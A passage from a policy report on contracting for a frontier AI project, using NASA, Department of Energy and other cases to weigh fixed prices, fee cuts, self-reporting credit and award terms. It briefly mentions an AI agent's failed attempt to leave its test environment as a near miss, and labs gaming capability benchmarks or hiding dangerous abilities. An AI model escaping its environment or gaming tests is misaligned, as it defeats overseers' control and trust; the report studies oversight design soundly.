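Boeing's cost-plus work on the Space Launch System also had persistent quality problems, so the trouble was not confined to fixed-price contracts. Cost-plus contracts can also be extremely expensive. In 2019, NASA hired Bechtel to build a mobile launch tower under a cost-plus-award-fee contract worth $383 million. By the time NASA stopped the work in February 2026, the contract had grown to almost $1.6 billion, according to NASA Watch's *NASA OIG Does Cleanup On All The Artemis Changes*.

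These are only a few cases, mostly involving one company, and people are more likely to remember contracts that go wrong. The cases are consistent with the safety panel's earlier observation, reported in Safety+Health's *NASA advisory panel looks at contractor safety, Mars mission risks*, that a contract's effect on safety depends on whether NASA or the contractor takes responsibility for each risk. A fixed price seems to make it easier for a buyer to stop checking the work, because the buyer has fewer rights to see it and less financial reason to use them.

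### The American preference for fixed prices

US policy has nonetheless moved towards fixed prices. Executive Order 14402, which President Trump signed on 30 April 2026, made them the default two months after the panel warned about using them for spacecraft development. Officials must justify any other type of contract in writing, according to the White House. The head of the agency must also approve it if it is worth more than $100 million at the defence department, $35 million at NASA or $10 million at most other agencies. Each agency also had to review its ten largest non-fixed-price contracts and try to renegotiate them.

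Research and development and the pre-production development of major systems are exempt from both the approval rule and the renegotiation. The order still requires a written justification for such contracts.

New text for Part 16 of the federal purchasing rules put the order into practice from 15 July 2026. Research and development remains exempt, but agencies are to consider a fixed price for part of a contract when they cannot use one for the whole, according to National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026). Agencies must also appoint someone to monitor performance and cost on each cost-reimbursement contract, which a buyer concerned about safety should want even without the rule.

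The preference for fixed-price contracts may not last. A law for fiscal year 2017 introduced a nearly identical rule for the defence department, requiring special approval for large cost-type contracts. The department loosened it in 2022, after Congress recognised that fixed prices might not suit every purchase, according to Fox Rothschild (2026). The policy could reverse several times during a decade-long AI project.

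A contract to train a frontier model would probably count as research and development, but an agency could instead describe it as the purchase of a service, as NASA did when it bought transport on Starliner while Boeing was still designing it. Because the example contract is worth $1,000 million, its cost-plus versions would then need the agency head's approval, and officials might choose a fixed price to avoid asking for it. An international project could ignore the American rules unless a US agency signed contracts on its behalf.

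### Milestones that pay for safety evidence

A fixed-price contract can make safety evidence part of what the client buys. The lab then cannot save money by skipping a test, because it does not get paid without it. NASA's commercial crew program offers examples of what to avoid. In its early stages, each company defined its own requirements for passing its main design reviews and then negotiated them with NASA, according to SpaceRef's *NASA IG Final Report*. In 2026 the inspector general recommended giving NASA access to simulator tests of hardware and software changes, according to Howell (2026), *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*. He also recommended withholding payments for a later Starliner mission until the spacecraft is certified, as quoted in Behind the Black's *NASA’s IG*.

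An AI project could adapt these lessons:

| Weak milestone | Stronger milestone |
|---|---|
| The lab completes a safety review that it designed | Independent engineers confirm that the lab has resolved their objections |
| The lab reports that its shutdown system works | Inspectors stop a run on the computers that will train the model |
| The model passes the lab's own tests | Outside testers deliver full results, favourable or not |
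| The lab starts work on the next model | Independent experts have accepted the safeguards on the current one |

The third row matters most because a lab that gets paid only when the model passes has a reason to make the test easier. Paying for complete results removes that reason if the contract also guarantees the testers' time and access.

Milestones cannot cover a danger that nobody foresaw, so the project could pay a fixed price for predictable work, such as preparing a data centre, and reimburse the cost of testing separately. Adding a $10 million test would then not directly reduce the lab's profit, though it could still delay a milestone. US rules also let an agency add an award fee to a fixed-price contract if the fee depends only on factors other than cost, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Executive Order Directs Agencies to Default to Fixed-Price (and Performance-Based) Contracting*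 (2026). A safety fee could meet that condition, but it would involve the same difficulties of judgment as other award fees.

Project leaders will be tempted to tie milestones to capability scores, which are easy to check and seem to measure what they are buying. Suppose one payment of $220 million depends on the model scoring 80 per cent on a set of difficult programming problems. The lab could collect the money for a model that is no better at real work by training it on similar problems, or by trying 20 versions and submitting the best. Safeguards that make the model refuse some requests might lower the score, so the lab would have a reason to wait until after the payment to add them.

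The larger problem is that programming skill also helps a model break into computers. The lab would earn $220 million for pushing the model towards an ability that might require it to stop, and could lose the payment if it stopped just short of the target score. Paying for a capability score does help safety in one way, by giving the lab a reason to show the model's full ability. A lab that fears crossing a capability threshold would prefer the model to look weak. If a project does pay for a score, it should give outside testers the exact version that achieved it and withhold the money until they finish testing for dangerous abilities.

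## Does cutting the fee after a safety failure work?

Besides withholding payment for unfinished work, a buyer can take back fees a contractor has already earned. The US Department of Energy can do this if a contractor breaks its safety or security obligations. In 2014 the department cut the Los Alamos operator's fee by 90 per cent, partly by using this power, after a mistake at the laboratory closed the country's only deep repository for nuclear weapons waste. The operator still lost far less than the accident cost.

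### How the clause works

The department calls this power "conditional payment of fee." The current wording for most contracts is in the Department of Energy's *Part 942*. The department edited it in June 2026 to make it more readable and did not intend to change the requirements, according to its *Class Deviation Findings and Determination* (2026). A related clause for companies that run whole sites, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), has the same percentages and cap.

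Officials first work out what the contractor has earned under the ordinary terms of the contract. They then decide separately whether it failed to meet a safety or security requirement, and how badly. If it had earned $40 million for the period, the possible cuts would be:

| Degree of failure | Examples | Share of the period's fee | Cut from $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A violation that could be expected to kill or seriously injure a worker; a leak of Top Secret information | 26–100% | $10.4–40 million |
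| Second | Breaking the approved safety plan; some near misses | 11–26% | $4.4–10.4 million |
| Third | Leaving known problems unfixed; not telling the department about an event | Up to 11% | Up to $4.4 million |

Failing to report is therefore a failure in itself. Not reporting a safety event is a third-degree failure, but a contractor that does not promptly report the loss of Top Secret information commits a first-degree failure.

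The official in charge of the contract must consider mitigating factors, such as how much control the contractor had over the event, what it had done to prevent the event, and whether it found the problem itself. The head of the contracting activity, a senior official, must approve any cut. That official must also approve any decision by the department to waive a cut that a failure would otherwise justify, which makes it harder for a lenient local office to overlook a failure.

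The percentages apply to each failure, but the total cut cannot exceed the fee for that six- or twelve-month period. If the department learns of a failure late, it can still make the cut and demand the money back. NASA had no such right to recover Boeing's award fees for the Space Launch System.

In the June 2026 version, the safety terms apply only to contracts in which the government also indemnifies the contractor against nuclear accidents. The clause therefore restores a little of the financial penalty that an indemnity like DuPont's removes.

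### The drum from Los Alamos

On 14 February 2014, a drum of plutonium waste from the Los Alamos laboratory ruptured underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. The leak contaminated a ventilation shaft and exposed 21 workers to low doses of radiation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident*. Los Alamos had packed highly acidic waste with organic cat litter to absorb moisture, and officials suspected that the litter had reacted with the waste. The state said that experts had told the laboratory to stop using organic materials as early as 2012, according to the Associated Press' *Feds dock Los Alamos lab in performance review*.

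The operator was the consortium that had replaced the University of California in 2006. The NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons agency, found a first-degree failure because the accident had caused more than $2.5 million in damage or cleanup costs. It paid the consortium $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million for the year.

The clause caused only part of this loss. Jacobson (2015) reports in *PERs Highlight Very Different Years for Los Alamos, Livermore in FY 2014* that the consortium was due a fixed fee of $17.1 million and had earned another $18.2 million for performance, and that the NNSA cancelled both. The remaining $6.25 million was for work for other government agencies. So the penalty took about $35 million, and the consortium had already missed about $22 million through low scores. Without the penalty, it would have received almost $42 million in the year of its worst accident.

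The accident cost much more than the $57 million the consortium lost in total. Green's *WIPP nuclear waste accident will cost US taxpayers $2 billion* puts the direct cost of the cleanup at $640 million and cites a newspaper estimate of up to $2 billion in total. The consortium's loss was about 9 per cent of the direct cleanup cost and 3 per cent of the $2 billion estimate. The consortium also lost time on its contract, and New Mexico fined the laboratory $36.6 million, though the department and the consortium disputed the state's authority to do so.

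The evaluation for the same year also shows how one buyer treated a pause. In 2013 Los Alamos had stopped most work at its plutonium facility over concerns about an accidental nuclear chain reaction. According to NNSA's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014), officials renegotiated the milestones that the pause affected and still rated the weapons work "very good", which earned $7 million of a possible $8 million. But they criticised the slow restart when scoring operations, a category that earned nothing. The drum alone would probably have ruined that score. Still, a contractor could conclude that the buyer will forgive a pause but penalise a slow restart.

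### A truck fire and a break-in

Nine days before the drum ruptured, a truck carrying salt caught fire in the same repository. Investigators thought leaked fuel or hydraulic fluid had touched a hot part of the engine system, and concluded the fire was preventable. The repository's operator, Nuclear Waste Partnership, had let flammable material build up on the truck and had switched off its automatic fire suppression. *DOE Imposes Maximum Possible Fee Reduction for WIPP Fire* (Nartker, 2014) reported that the department called this a second-degree failure and cut the operator's fee for the year by 25 per cent, the most its contract allowed. The cut was about $2 million, and the operator could recover half by making agreed corrections. The department estimated the damage at $2.5 million or more.

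The 2012 break-in at Y-12, a Tennessee plant that stores bomb-grade uranium, led to a larger fee reduction through a different mechanism. Three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached the building that holds the uranium. Huotari (2013), in *Security breach costs B&W Y-12 $12.2 million*, reports that the plant's operator lost its entire security fee plus another $10 million for poor management. The operator still earned $35.9 million of a possible $60.9 million.

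These figures imply that the fee for security was only about $2.2 million, or less than 4 per cent of the total. Before the break-in, the operator could have neglected security entirely and expected to lose very little under the normal scoring. The NNSA took most of the money through a deduction it decided on after the break-in. Deciding later gave officials useful freedom, but a penalty the contractor does not anticipate cannot make it more careful.

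### Do contractors behave better afterwards?

There is some evidence that managers respond when officials withhold rewards. In 2013, the NNSA heavily criticised the leadership of the Livermore laboratory's operator and denied the operator a contract extension. The laboratory got a new director and filled several other senior posts, and the operator earned 87 per cent of its at-risk fee the next year. However, the criticism was about leadership rather than an accident, and an unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a better one anyway.

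The record after accidents is less encouraging. In May 2021 a machine at the New Mexico repository crushed a worker's hand, and surgeons amputated parts of two fingers. The department withheld $889,423 from Nuclear Waste Partnership, the company it had already penalised for the truck fire, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP prime gets $890K fee deduction after workplace accident results in amputation* (2022). Investigators found weaknesses in how the company identified hazards, trained workers and reported injuries. The two accidents were seven years apart and quite different, so the first penalty may still have prevented other accidents, though there is no way to count them.

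Los Alamos had a similar history. The NNSA withheld most of the University of California's fee for 2004, yet ten years later the laboratory made a much more expensive mistake under a consortium that included the university. Kaiser-Hill also had serious incidents at Rocky Flats after the department cut the company's fee in 2000.

The buyer can also undo the effect of its own penalty. After the 2014 accidents, the department cut the operator's fee for unsafe work but also set a deadline of March 2016 for reopening the repository, knowing there was only a 1 per cent chance of meeting it. The department later admitted that the pressure had "contributed to poor safety practices" during the recovery, according to Fox News' *Feds highly likely nuclear dump will open in December*. GAO's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Recovery Demonstrates Cost and Schedule Requirements* (2016) found that the recovery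 still finished nearly nine months late and about $64 million over the estimate.

There is little public evidence on how consistently the department uses the clause, but it has treated contractors in general unevenly. In 2012 the Los Alamos consortium scored 68 per cent, below the 80 per cent it needed for a contract extension. An NNSA official waived the requirement and gave the consortium extra fee, according to *More WIPP Fallout* (2014), a statement by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that monitors the laboratory. Congress then required the agency to report such waivers.

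Contractors may also recover some of the cost of a penalty through other payments. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit of the Department of Energy's Management of Contractor Fines, Penalties* (2016) cites an earlier audit finding that the department had reimbursed contractors for questionable legal costs connected with fines.

### Is the penalty unfair or too small?

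Contractors raised most of their objections while the department was drafting the clause. They argued that it should cut fees less when a contractor was less to blame, and should not punish contractors for problems they had inherited or for reporting their own mistakes. They also found phrases such as "reasonably expected to result in" too vague. The department made officials consider mitigating factors and allowed cuts only when the contractor had broken the contract (Federal Register, 2003). It also lowered the maximum cut from 50 to 25 per cent for second-degree failures and from 25 to 10 per cent for third-degree failures, close to today's limits.

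Whether a contractor loses its fee can still depend on luck. The finding against Los Alamos depended on the size of the damage, so a laboratory that packed an identical drum could have kept its fee if the drum had not burst. The current clause partly addresses this by covering violations that could be expected to cause serious harm, even if they did not. However, officials are much more likely to hear about violations that cause damage.

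Fault is also often shared. At Y-12, a separate company supplied the guards, and it lost its contract after the break-in, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Security breach given due consideration in Y-12, Pantex award* (2013). The government was partly responsible too, because in the previous evaluation the NNSA had accepted the operator's description of its own security management as "excellent". But Oak Ridge Today's *Y-12 evaluation* (2013) quotes the NNSA's view that the operator's response on the day was "slow, disoriented" and that federal officials had to step in.

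James Conca, a nuclear waste specialist, told the Los Angeles Times that the drum was one person's terrible mistake and that taking 90 per cent of the profit "doesn't fix anything". This is hard to accept if the laboratory really had a warning two years earlier, because managers are responsible for getting such warnings to the people who pack the drums.

The objection about defensive reporting is more serious. The NNSA acknowledged that Los Alamos had disclosed its failures in handling the waste, but still cancelled the whole fixed and performance fee. Nobody could have hidden a radiation leak that closed the repository, so the disclosure may have deserved little credit. But a manager at another site who knew of a problem that nobody else had noticed could reasonably wonder whether reporting it would bring any credit.

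Outside critics think the department is too soft. Nuclear Watch New Mexico and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, had asked for a cut of at least half at Los Alamos and welcomed the larger one. They also wanted the government to consider putting the contract out to bid. POGO argues in *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent* that cutting fees "should only be the beginning". The terms for the truck fire support the critics, since the operator could earn back $1 million by correcting faults that it should have prevented. Repayment may speed up the repairs, but other contractors can then expect to lose only half the announced penalty.

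### The limits of a capped penalty

For frontier AI, the cap is the clause's main weakness. The example contract's $80 million fixed fee averages $4 million a month, so a lab could lose at most $48 million for a 12-month period. That is about 0.05 per cent of a $100 billion disaster, whereas the Los Alamos consortium lost at least 3 per cent of what its accident cost. The cut would also come too late to prevent the harm.

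The cap can also remove the fee's incentive for safety partway through a period. A lab that expects to lose its whole fee for a serious failure in February has no more fee to lose until the next period begins. Shorter periods would restore the incentive sooner but would put less money at stake in each.

For an AI project, the more useful part of the clause is its list of failures that count even if they cause no harm, such as ignoring an approved safety plan or failing to report an event. Shavell's argument suggests that a modest penalty for carelessness can work where a penalty for the disaster cannot. An AI contract could list failures such as training without the agreed safeguards, giving outside testers the wrong version of a model, or not reporting a warning sign promptly.

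Even these penalties would deter a lab only if they exceeded what it gains by breaking the rules. Suppose a lab finds signs of a dangerous ability, and reporting them would lead to a two-month pause that costs it $40 million under the incentive fee described earlier. If the buyer treated concealment as a first-degree failure and took the full $48 million, the lab would still profit from hiding the signs unless the chance of discovery were above 83 per cent. With the minimum first-degree cut of 26 per cent, or $12.5 million, it would profit even if the buyer always found out. Under the Energy Department's clause, an unreported safety event is a third-degree failure, which would cost the lab at most $5.3 million.

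If the buyer adjusted the cost and schedule targets for justified pauses, the lab would not earn a higher fee by hiding signs of a safety problem, and even a small fee cut after a safety failure would give it a reason to report them.

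## Does credit for self-reporting bring failures to light?

A contractor usually learns of a failure before the buyer does, and any penalty for the failure gives the contractor a reason to hide it. The buyer can weaken that reason by reducing the penalty for failures that the contractor reports itself. Experience with nuclear sites, factories and pilots suggests that reduced penalties do bring in reports. But many of the reports are about minor problems, and companies report more when they think inspectors are watching.

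### The price of reporting

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which the authorities catch only some offenders. Suppose a buyer has a 20 per cent chance of finding a violation that a lab hides, and would then charge the lab $10 million. Hiding the violation costs the lab $2 million on average, so if the buyer charges $1.9 million for a reported violation, the lab does better to report it. The lab also faces a known charge instead of an uncertain one, and the buyer doesn't have to spend money finding the violation.

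The lab still expects to pay almost as much for each violation as before, so it has almost as much reason to avoid one. A complete amnesty would weaken that reason. The lab will take a $1.5 million precaution that would prevent one violation if reporting a violation costs $1.9 million, but not if reporting costs nothing.

This example assumes that the lab already knows about the violation. Suppose instead there is a 30 per cent chance of a serious fault in the lab's monitoring, and an audit to find it would cost $500,000. If the lab doesn't look, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $600,000. If it audits and reports any fault for $1.9 million, it expects to pay $1.07 million in total, so it does better not to look. The audit is worthwhile for the lab only if the charge for a reported fault is below about $330,000, or if the buyer punishes the lab more heavily for faults it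 should have found.

A discount on the penalty is not enough if reporting would also cause an expensive pause. The two-month pause costs the lab $40 million under the incentive fee. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, reporting would be worthwhile only if the penalty for hiding a failure exceeded $160 million, even if reporting itself carried no penalty. That is twice the lab's target fee, so adjusting the cost and schedule targets for justified pauses is more practical than relying on such a large penalty.

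### How the Energy Department gives credit

The US Department of Energy can fine its contractors as well as cut their fees. Congress authorised fines for nuclear safety violations in 1988 and for worker safety violations in 2002, both for contractors that the government indemnifies against nuclear accidents. The rules are in Parts 820 and 851 of the department's regulations. The department may not use both a fine and a fee cut for the same worker safety violation, according to its *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026). It decides fines and fee cuts separately for nuclear safety violations.

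The nuclear safety policy in force in July 2026, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (1993), allows a fine of up to $262,614 per violation per day. The base fine depends on severity:

| Severity level | Type of violation | Base fine | With full credit for reporting only | With no credit and poor corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Actual harm or a high potential for it | $263,000 | $131,000 | $263,000 (the legal maximum) |
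| II | Significant carelessness that could lead to harm | $131,000 | $66,000 | $197,000 |
| III | Less serious, but more than minor | $26,000 | $13,000 | $39,000 |

A contractor that finds a violation and promptly reports it can get up to 50 per cent off the base fine. Thorough corrective action can take off up to another 50 per cent, while slow or minimal action can add as much. A contractor that reports and corrects a problem well may therefore pay nothing. If it knew or should have known about the violation and didn't report it, the department can fine it for each day. Failing to report a Level II violation for 30 days could cost about $3.9 million.

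Contractors report the more serious problems through the voluntary Noncompliance Tracking System. They can record less serious ones in their own systems and still get credit if the department has access and the record does not seriously understate the problem.

The department refuses credit for reporting if the contractor reports late or fails to make the site safe at once. It normally refuses credit if its own officials had to press the contractor to report. It also generally gives no credit when an accident reveals a fault that the contractor could have found earlier. This last rule gives contractors a reason to pay for audits, because a company that avoids looking for problems cannot expect a discount after an accident exposes them.

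### The overdue crane

Mid-America Conversion Services runs a plant in Ohio that processes depleted uranium hexafluoride, a by-product of uranium enrichment. In September 2021 its managers moved several jobs from a Wednesday night shift to Monday night to finish them early. The jobs needed a crane whose monthly and annual inspections were scheduled for Wednesday morning, so workers used it after its inspection deadline had passed. The company noticed the next day, investigated and changed its procedures.

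The department investigated the plant after receiving allegations of wider safety problems. It found that at least five times in 2022, workers loaded hydrofluoric acid when nobody present held the required operator's qualification. In January 2026, more than four years after the crane incident, the Department of Energy's *Final Notice of Violation* (2026) fined the company $131,000 for each of three Level II violations, which covered management, training and the company's failure to correct the causes. The fines totaled $393,000, with no credit for reporting or corrective action.

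The company argued that it had found the crane problem quickly, that the cause was an isolated human error and that nobody was hurt. The department replied that the overdue crane was only a symptom of a planning process that let managers order work the company's own procedures prohibited, and that the company had not recognised this. One of the company's corrections was to have workers take overdue cranes out of service when they filled in a checklist, but workers had already failed to use that same checklist. The department's local office had also found one of the training problems before the company did.

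It was reasonable to refuse credit for problems the company never identified. But on the crane, it got no more credit for finding the error within a day than it would have for saying nothing. An AI lab that notices strange behaviour in a model will often misjudge the cause at first, so a public project should credit the report even if the lab's explanation turns out to be wrong.

### Will contractors still expect to get caught?

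A discount for self-reporting is worth less when violations are less likely to be discovered. If the chance of discovery in the earlier example fell from 20 to 10 per cent, the buyer would have to charge less than $1 million for a reported violation to keep reporting worthwhile. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025) describes "significantly reduced federal staffing" in its oversight office, although the number of investigations and enforcement outcomes rose.

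The office issued 18 enforcement outcomes that year, including ten warning letters. Twelve of the 18 concerned worker safety, and all twelve followed conspicuous events, such as an explosion, two finger amputations and a death during tree removal. This suggests that many serious cases still begin with an accident. The list cannot show how many contractors report their own problems, because the department usually takes no action when a contractor reports and fixes a less significant one.

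In January 2026 the Department of Energy proposed looser worker safety rules for contractors under its Office of Nuclear Energy. Before acting against one of these contractors, enforcement staff would have to consult the head of the local field office or the official who can approve the facility's safety analysis. This requirement could give officials who want a project finished some influence over its penalties, which is the same conflict of interest that weakened the safety score at Rocky Flats.

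The department also cut hundreds of pages from its nuclear safety rules, according to a National Public Radio investigation summarised in ExchangeMonitor's *DOE rewrites nuclear safety rules under Trump White House, NPR reports* (2026). With fewer rules, contractors have fewer violations to report, so the number of reports could fall even if safety does not improve.

### Evidence from factories and pilots

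The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered a similar discount since 1995. It waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and meets other conditions, such as correcting it promptly. A company that discovers the violation some other way can still get 75 per cent off that part. In either case, the agency can recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

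*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) used data on facilities that had used this policy, and found that facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently targeted them for enforcement. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same researchers, found that facilities that reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these facilities, which seems to have been justified. However, companies that volunteer may already have decided to improve, so the discount may not explain all of the improvement.

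Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) were more sceptical in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. They compared self-reported violations with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, being more likely to involve paperwork and less likely to involve emissions. A buyer that judged such a scheme by the number of reports could easily think it was working while companies did not report their worst problems.

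Aviation relies more on confidentiality. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier, but United's warning had not reached TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting scheme, and in 1976 handed the processing of reports to NASA, which does not punish pilots. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, but the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

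The scheme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Airline travel has become much safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, training and warning systems contributed too, so nobody can credit the improvement to the reports alone. Because the reports are voluntary, they cannot show how often a given mistake happens.

A buyer can use random inspections to measure an AI lab's honesty separately from its safety. Suppose inspectors find 20 faults, 10 of which the lab had already reported. If a similar inspection a year later finds 10 faults, 9 of which the lab had reported, the lab has probably become both safer and more honest. The buyer could not tell this from the number of reports alone, which might have gone up or down.

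### What should an AI lab report, and to whom?

AI companies already disclose some problems without a contractual discount. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the security incident and the preliminary evidence about a model's cybersecurity abilities that led it to pause training in August 2026. But a company that discloses by choice also decides what to leave out and how long to wait, so a contract should require reporting by a deadline.

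For an AI project, "prompt" should mean much sooner than 21 days. The contract could require a brief notice within 24 hours of the first credible sign of a dangerous ability, and fuller test results within ten days. Both deadlines should be counted from when an employee or an automated monitor records the sign. If they were counted from when managers agreed on what the sign meant, managers could delay the report by continuing to argue. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that such evidence can remain ambiguous for a long time. The same deadlines could apply to near misses, such as an AI agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment.

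The report should go to an independent safety office rather than to the managers responsible for delivery. The TWA crash suggests that this office should also warn other labs of dangers they may share, after removing details that would help someone misuse a model.

To discourage trivial disclosures, the project should offer credit only as a reduction in a penalty the lab would otherwise owe. Reporting a harmless formatting error would then earn the lab nothing, whereas a bonus of $10,000 per report could lead it to file hundreds of such reports. The lab could record minor problems in a log open to inspectors, and would lose its credit if it had hidden a serious problem there.

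### When employees know first

A company and its employees may disagree about what to report. Angelucci and Han note that reporting schemes for companies often also protect the employees involved, but that schemes for employees to report on their own are rare. An AI project would need both kinds of scheme, because a researcher may see a danger that managers would prefer not to report.

The contract could specify which outside evaluators staff may contact about safety concerns and what they may share. It could also treat retaliation against employees who raise such concerns as a safety violation. The Energy Department's policy allows this for nuclear safety concerns, although the department waits for any other legal proceedings about the retaliation to finish before it acts.

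Protecting employees who report violations also makes the company more likely to report them itself. Suppose 20 people at a lab know about a hidden violation, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of telling the buyer. The chance that at least one tells is 64 per cent. If the penalty for hiding the violation is $10 million, the expected penalty is $6.4 million, and the lab would prefer to report if doing so cost less than that. If all 20 fear dismissal, the chance could be close to zero, and even a large discount for self-reporting would give the lab little reason to report.

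## Can the prospect of future work reward caution?

A fee cut can cost a lab at most one period's fee, which may be less than the lab gains by hiding a dangerous ability. The buyer can put more money at stake by making later work depend on how carefully the lab behaves now.

A buyer can use the prospect of future work as an incentive in several ways. An award term is a contract extension that the contractor earns by good performance, so the reward is extra years of work instead of extra cash. An option is the buyer's right to extend the contract on terms agreed at the start. The buyer can decline an option even if the contractor has done everything well, so an option gives the contractor less assurance of future work than an award term does. A past-performance rating is a record that officials consult when the company bids for other contracts, including those of other agencies. The buyer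 can also hold a new competition when the contract ends, which the existing contractor may lose.

### What is a future contract worth?

Suppose a lab earns a fee of V each year from a long-running project. It can make a one-time gain of G by cutting corners, but the buyer will then replace it. The lab values a dollar next year at δ dollars today. It does better to behave well if:

δV / (1 − δ) ≥ G

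The left side adds up all the future fees, which are worth δV for next year, δ²V for the year after, and so on. With a fee of $80 million a year and a δ of 0.9, they are worth $720 million, or nine times the annual fee.

The lab would care much less about the future if it expected the contract to lose its value soon. A government might withdraw, for example, or a new technique might make the work obsolete. If there is a 50% chance of this each year, δ falls to 0.45 and the threat is worth only about $65 million.

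The formula also assumes that the buyer always notices the misconduct and replaces the lab. In the earlier comparison of fee formulas, a lab gained $40 million by skipping a two-month test campaign. The table shows how likely the buyer must be to catch and replace the lab for skipping the tests to become unprofitable.

| Future of the contract | Value of future fees | Chance of replacement needed to deter a $40 million shortcut |
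|---|---|---|
| Continues indefinitely | $720 million | 6% |
| Three more years | $195 million | 21% |
| Even chance each year of losing its value | $65 million | 61% |
| No further work | $0 | No chance is high enough |

A project to build AGI would probably have its most dangerous model near the end, when the lab has the least future work to lose.

### How the operator of Los Alamos lost its extensions

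The US Department of Energy introduced award terms as a trial at the Sandia laboratory in fiscal year 2004. GAO's *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report on the Los Alamos* (2019) reports that the department then extended them to other sites without first evaluating the trial, although GAO had recommended that it do so. The consortium that took over Los Alamos in 2006 had a seven-year contract and could earn up to 13 more years, which would have kept it there until 2026.

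After a drum of waste from the laboratory burst in 2014, the NNSA refused the consortium that year's extension and took back one it had already earned. The consortium also missed the extension for 2015. Physics Today's *What went wrong with the Los Alamos contract?* (2016) reports that the consortium needed at least 51 points out of 100 in each of six categories, but scored 49 in operations and infrastructure. Safety was one of its weak points in that category, and an accident at an electrical substation had injured nine workers that May. Under a "four strikes" rule, the consortium could then earn no more extensions.

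The consortium's fees are a better measure of what its owners lost than the unrealised value of the contract, which Tabirian (2016), in *Los Alamos Lab Tripped Up by Another Hazardous Year*, put at $17 billion to $19 billion. That figure was the laboratory's budget, most of which the consortium would have spent on running the laboratory. The consortium earned $51.7 million in fees for 2015, according to Kramer (2016), in *Los Alamos contract extended for another year*, so eight more years at that rate would have brought in about $410 million. That is seven times what it lost in fees for 2014, although it would have had to earn most of those extra years through good performance.

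The NNSA then undid part of the penalty by giving the consortium back the year it had taken away after the accident. The agency was about to put the Sandia contract out to bid and would have struggled to run two large competitions at once, so it let the consortium stay until the autumn of 2018.

Four teams bid for the new contract, and Triad won it in June 2018. The competition cost about $14.8 million, and the NNSA expected a lower fee to save about $76 million over ten years. But the University of California belonged to both the old consortium and the winning team (*UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract*, Physics Today, 2018), so it kept a share of the work after the consortium lost the contract.

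NNSA officials told GAO that they held the competition mainly to get better performance, especially on safety. The new contract includes a clause on improving the laboratory's safety culture. Yet in its first evaluation of Triad, the NNSA wrote that the company "has not proven to be a learning organization", citing repeat injuries and problems with waste. *NNSA Cites Frustrations With Kansas City, Los Alamos in 2019 Contractor Evaluations* (Leone, 2020) reports that Triad earned about 65 per cent of its available award fee.

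Triad's contract has no award terms. It runs for five years, with five one-year options, so the NNSA could have reviewed Triad's safety record each year before deciding whether to extend. Instead, it exercised all five options at once, extending the contract to November 2028, according to Defense Daily's *LANL Prime Is Latest To Have Entire Option Package Picked Up*. It had already done the same for two other nuclear weapons contractors that year. This gave the laboratory some stability, but the NNSA could no longer threaten to withhold the five option years, which make up half of the contract's possible length.

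### Did the old operator stop trying?

From December 2015, the consortium knew that good work could no longer earn it a contract extension. If the prospect of extensions had been keeping it careful, its performance should have declined after that.

There was no general decline in the consortium's performance. The NNSA rated it "very good" for fiscal year 2016, according to the Associated Press (2017). NNSA's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Fiscal Year 2016 Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2016) praised its progress in restarting the plutonium facility, but called the pace of improvements to prevent accidental nuclear chain reactions "unacceptably slow". In the consortium's last year, its weapons work again exceeded expectations, but NNSA's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2018) also describes a rise in serious security incidents and failures in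 accounting for nuclear material. In one case, the laboratory resumed operations without finishing a physical inventory.

Los Alamos had been stronger at science than at security long before the consortium lost the contract, so these lapses are weak evidence that the consortium had stopped trying. It could also still earn an annual fee, and the University of California could hope to win the next competition. Most employees could expect to keep their jobs under a new operator, and the laboratory's director told them that the laboratory was bigger than the contract. Their job security may have kept standards up after the loss, but it also means the threat of losing the contract had never applied to most of the people doing the work.

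The Livermore laboratory had a nearly identical contract and much the same corporate partners, but it avoided such conspicuous accidents. A former Los Alamos official told Physics Today that the two laboratories had different cultures. If so, award terms affected safety less than the habits of the people already there.

### A utility that scored its suppliers

Better evidence comes from Acea, which supplies electricity and water in the Rome area. In 2007, after some fatal accidents, it changed how it inspected the contractors that maintain its power grid. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) analyses 8,974 audits of 73 contractors from the next ten years.

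Each week Acea chose work sites at random and sent teams of three engineers, also chosen at random, to inspect them. The engineers had a list of 136 items, ranging from workers' helmets to the materials used, and marked each item they could check as a pass or a fail. A contractor's index was the weighted share of items it had passed in the previous 12 months. At first, Acea did not tell the contractors what the new audits were for. In December 2007 it announced that it would choose future contractors by a score:

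score = 0.75 × discount on the maximum price + 0.25 × index

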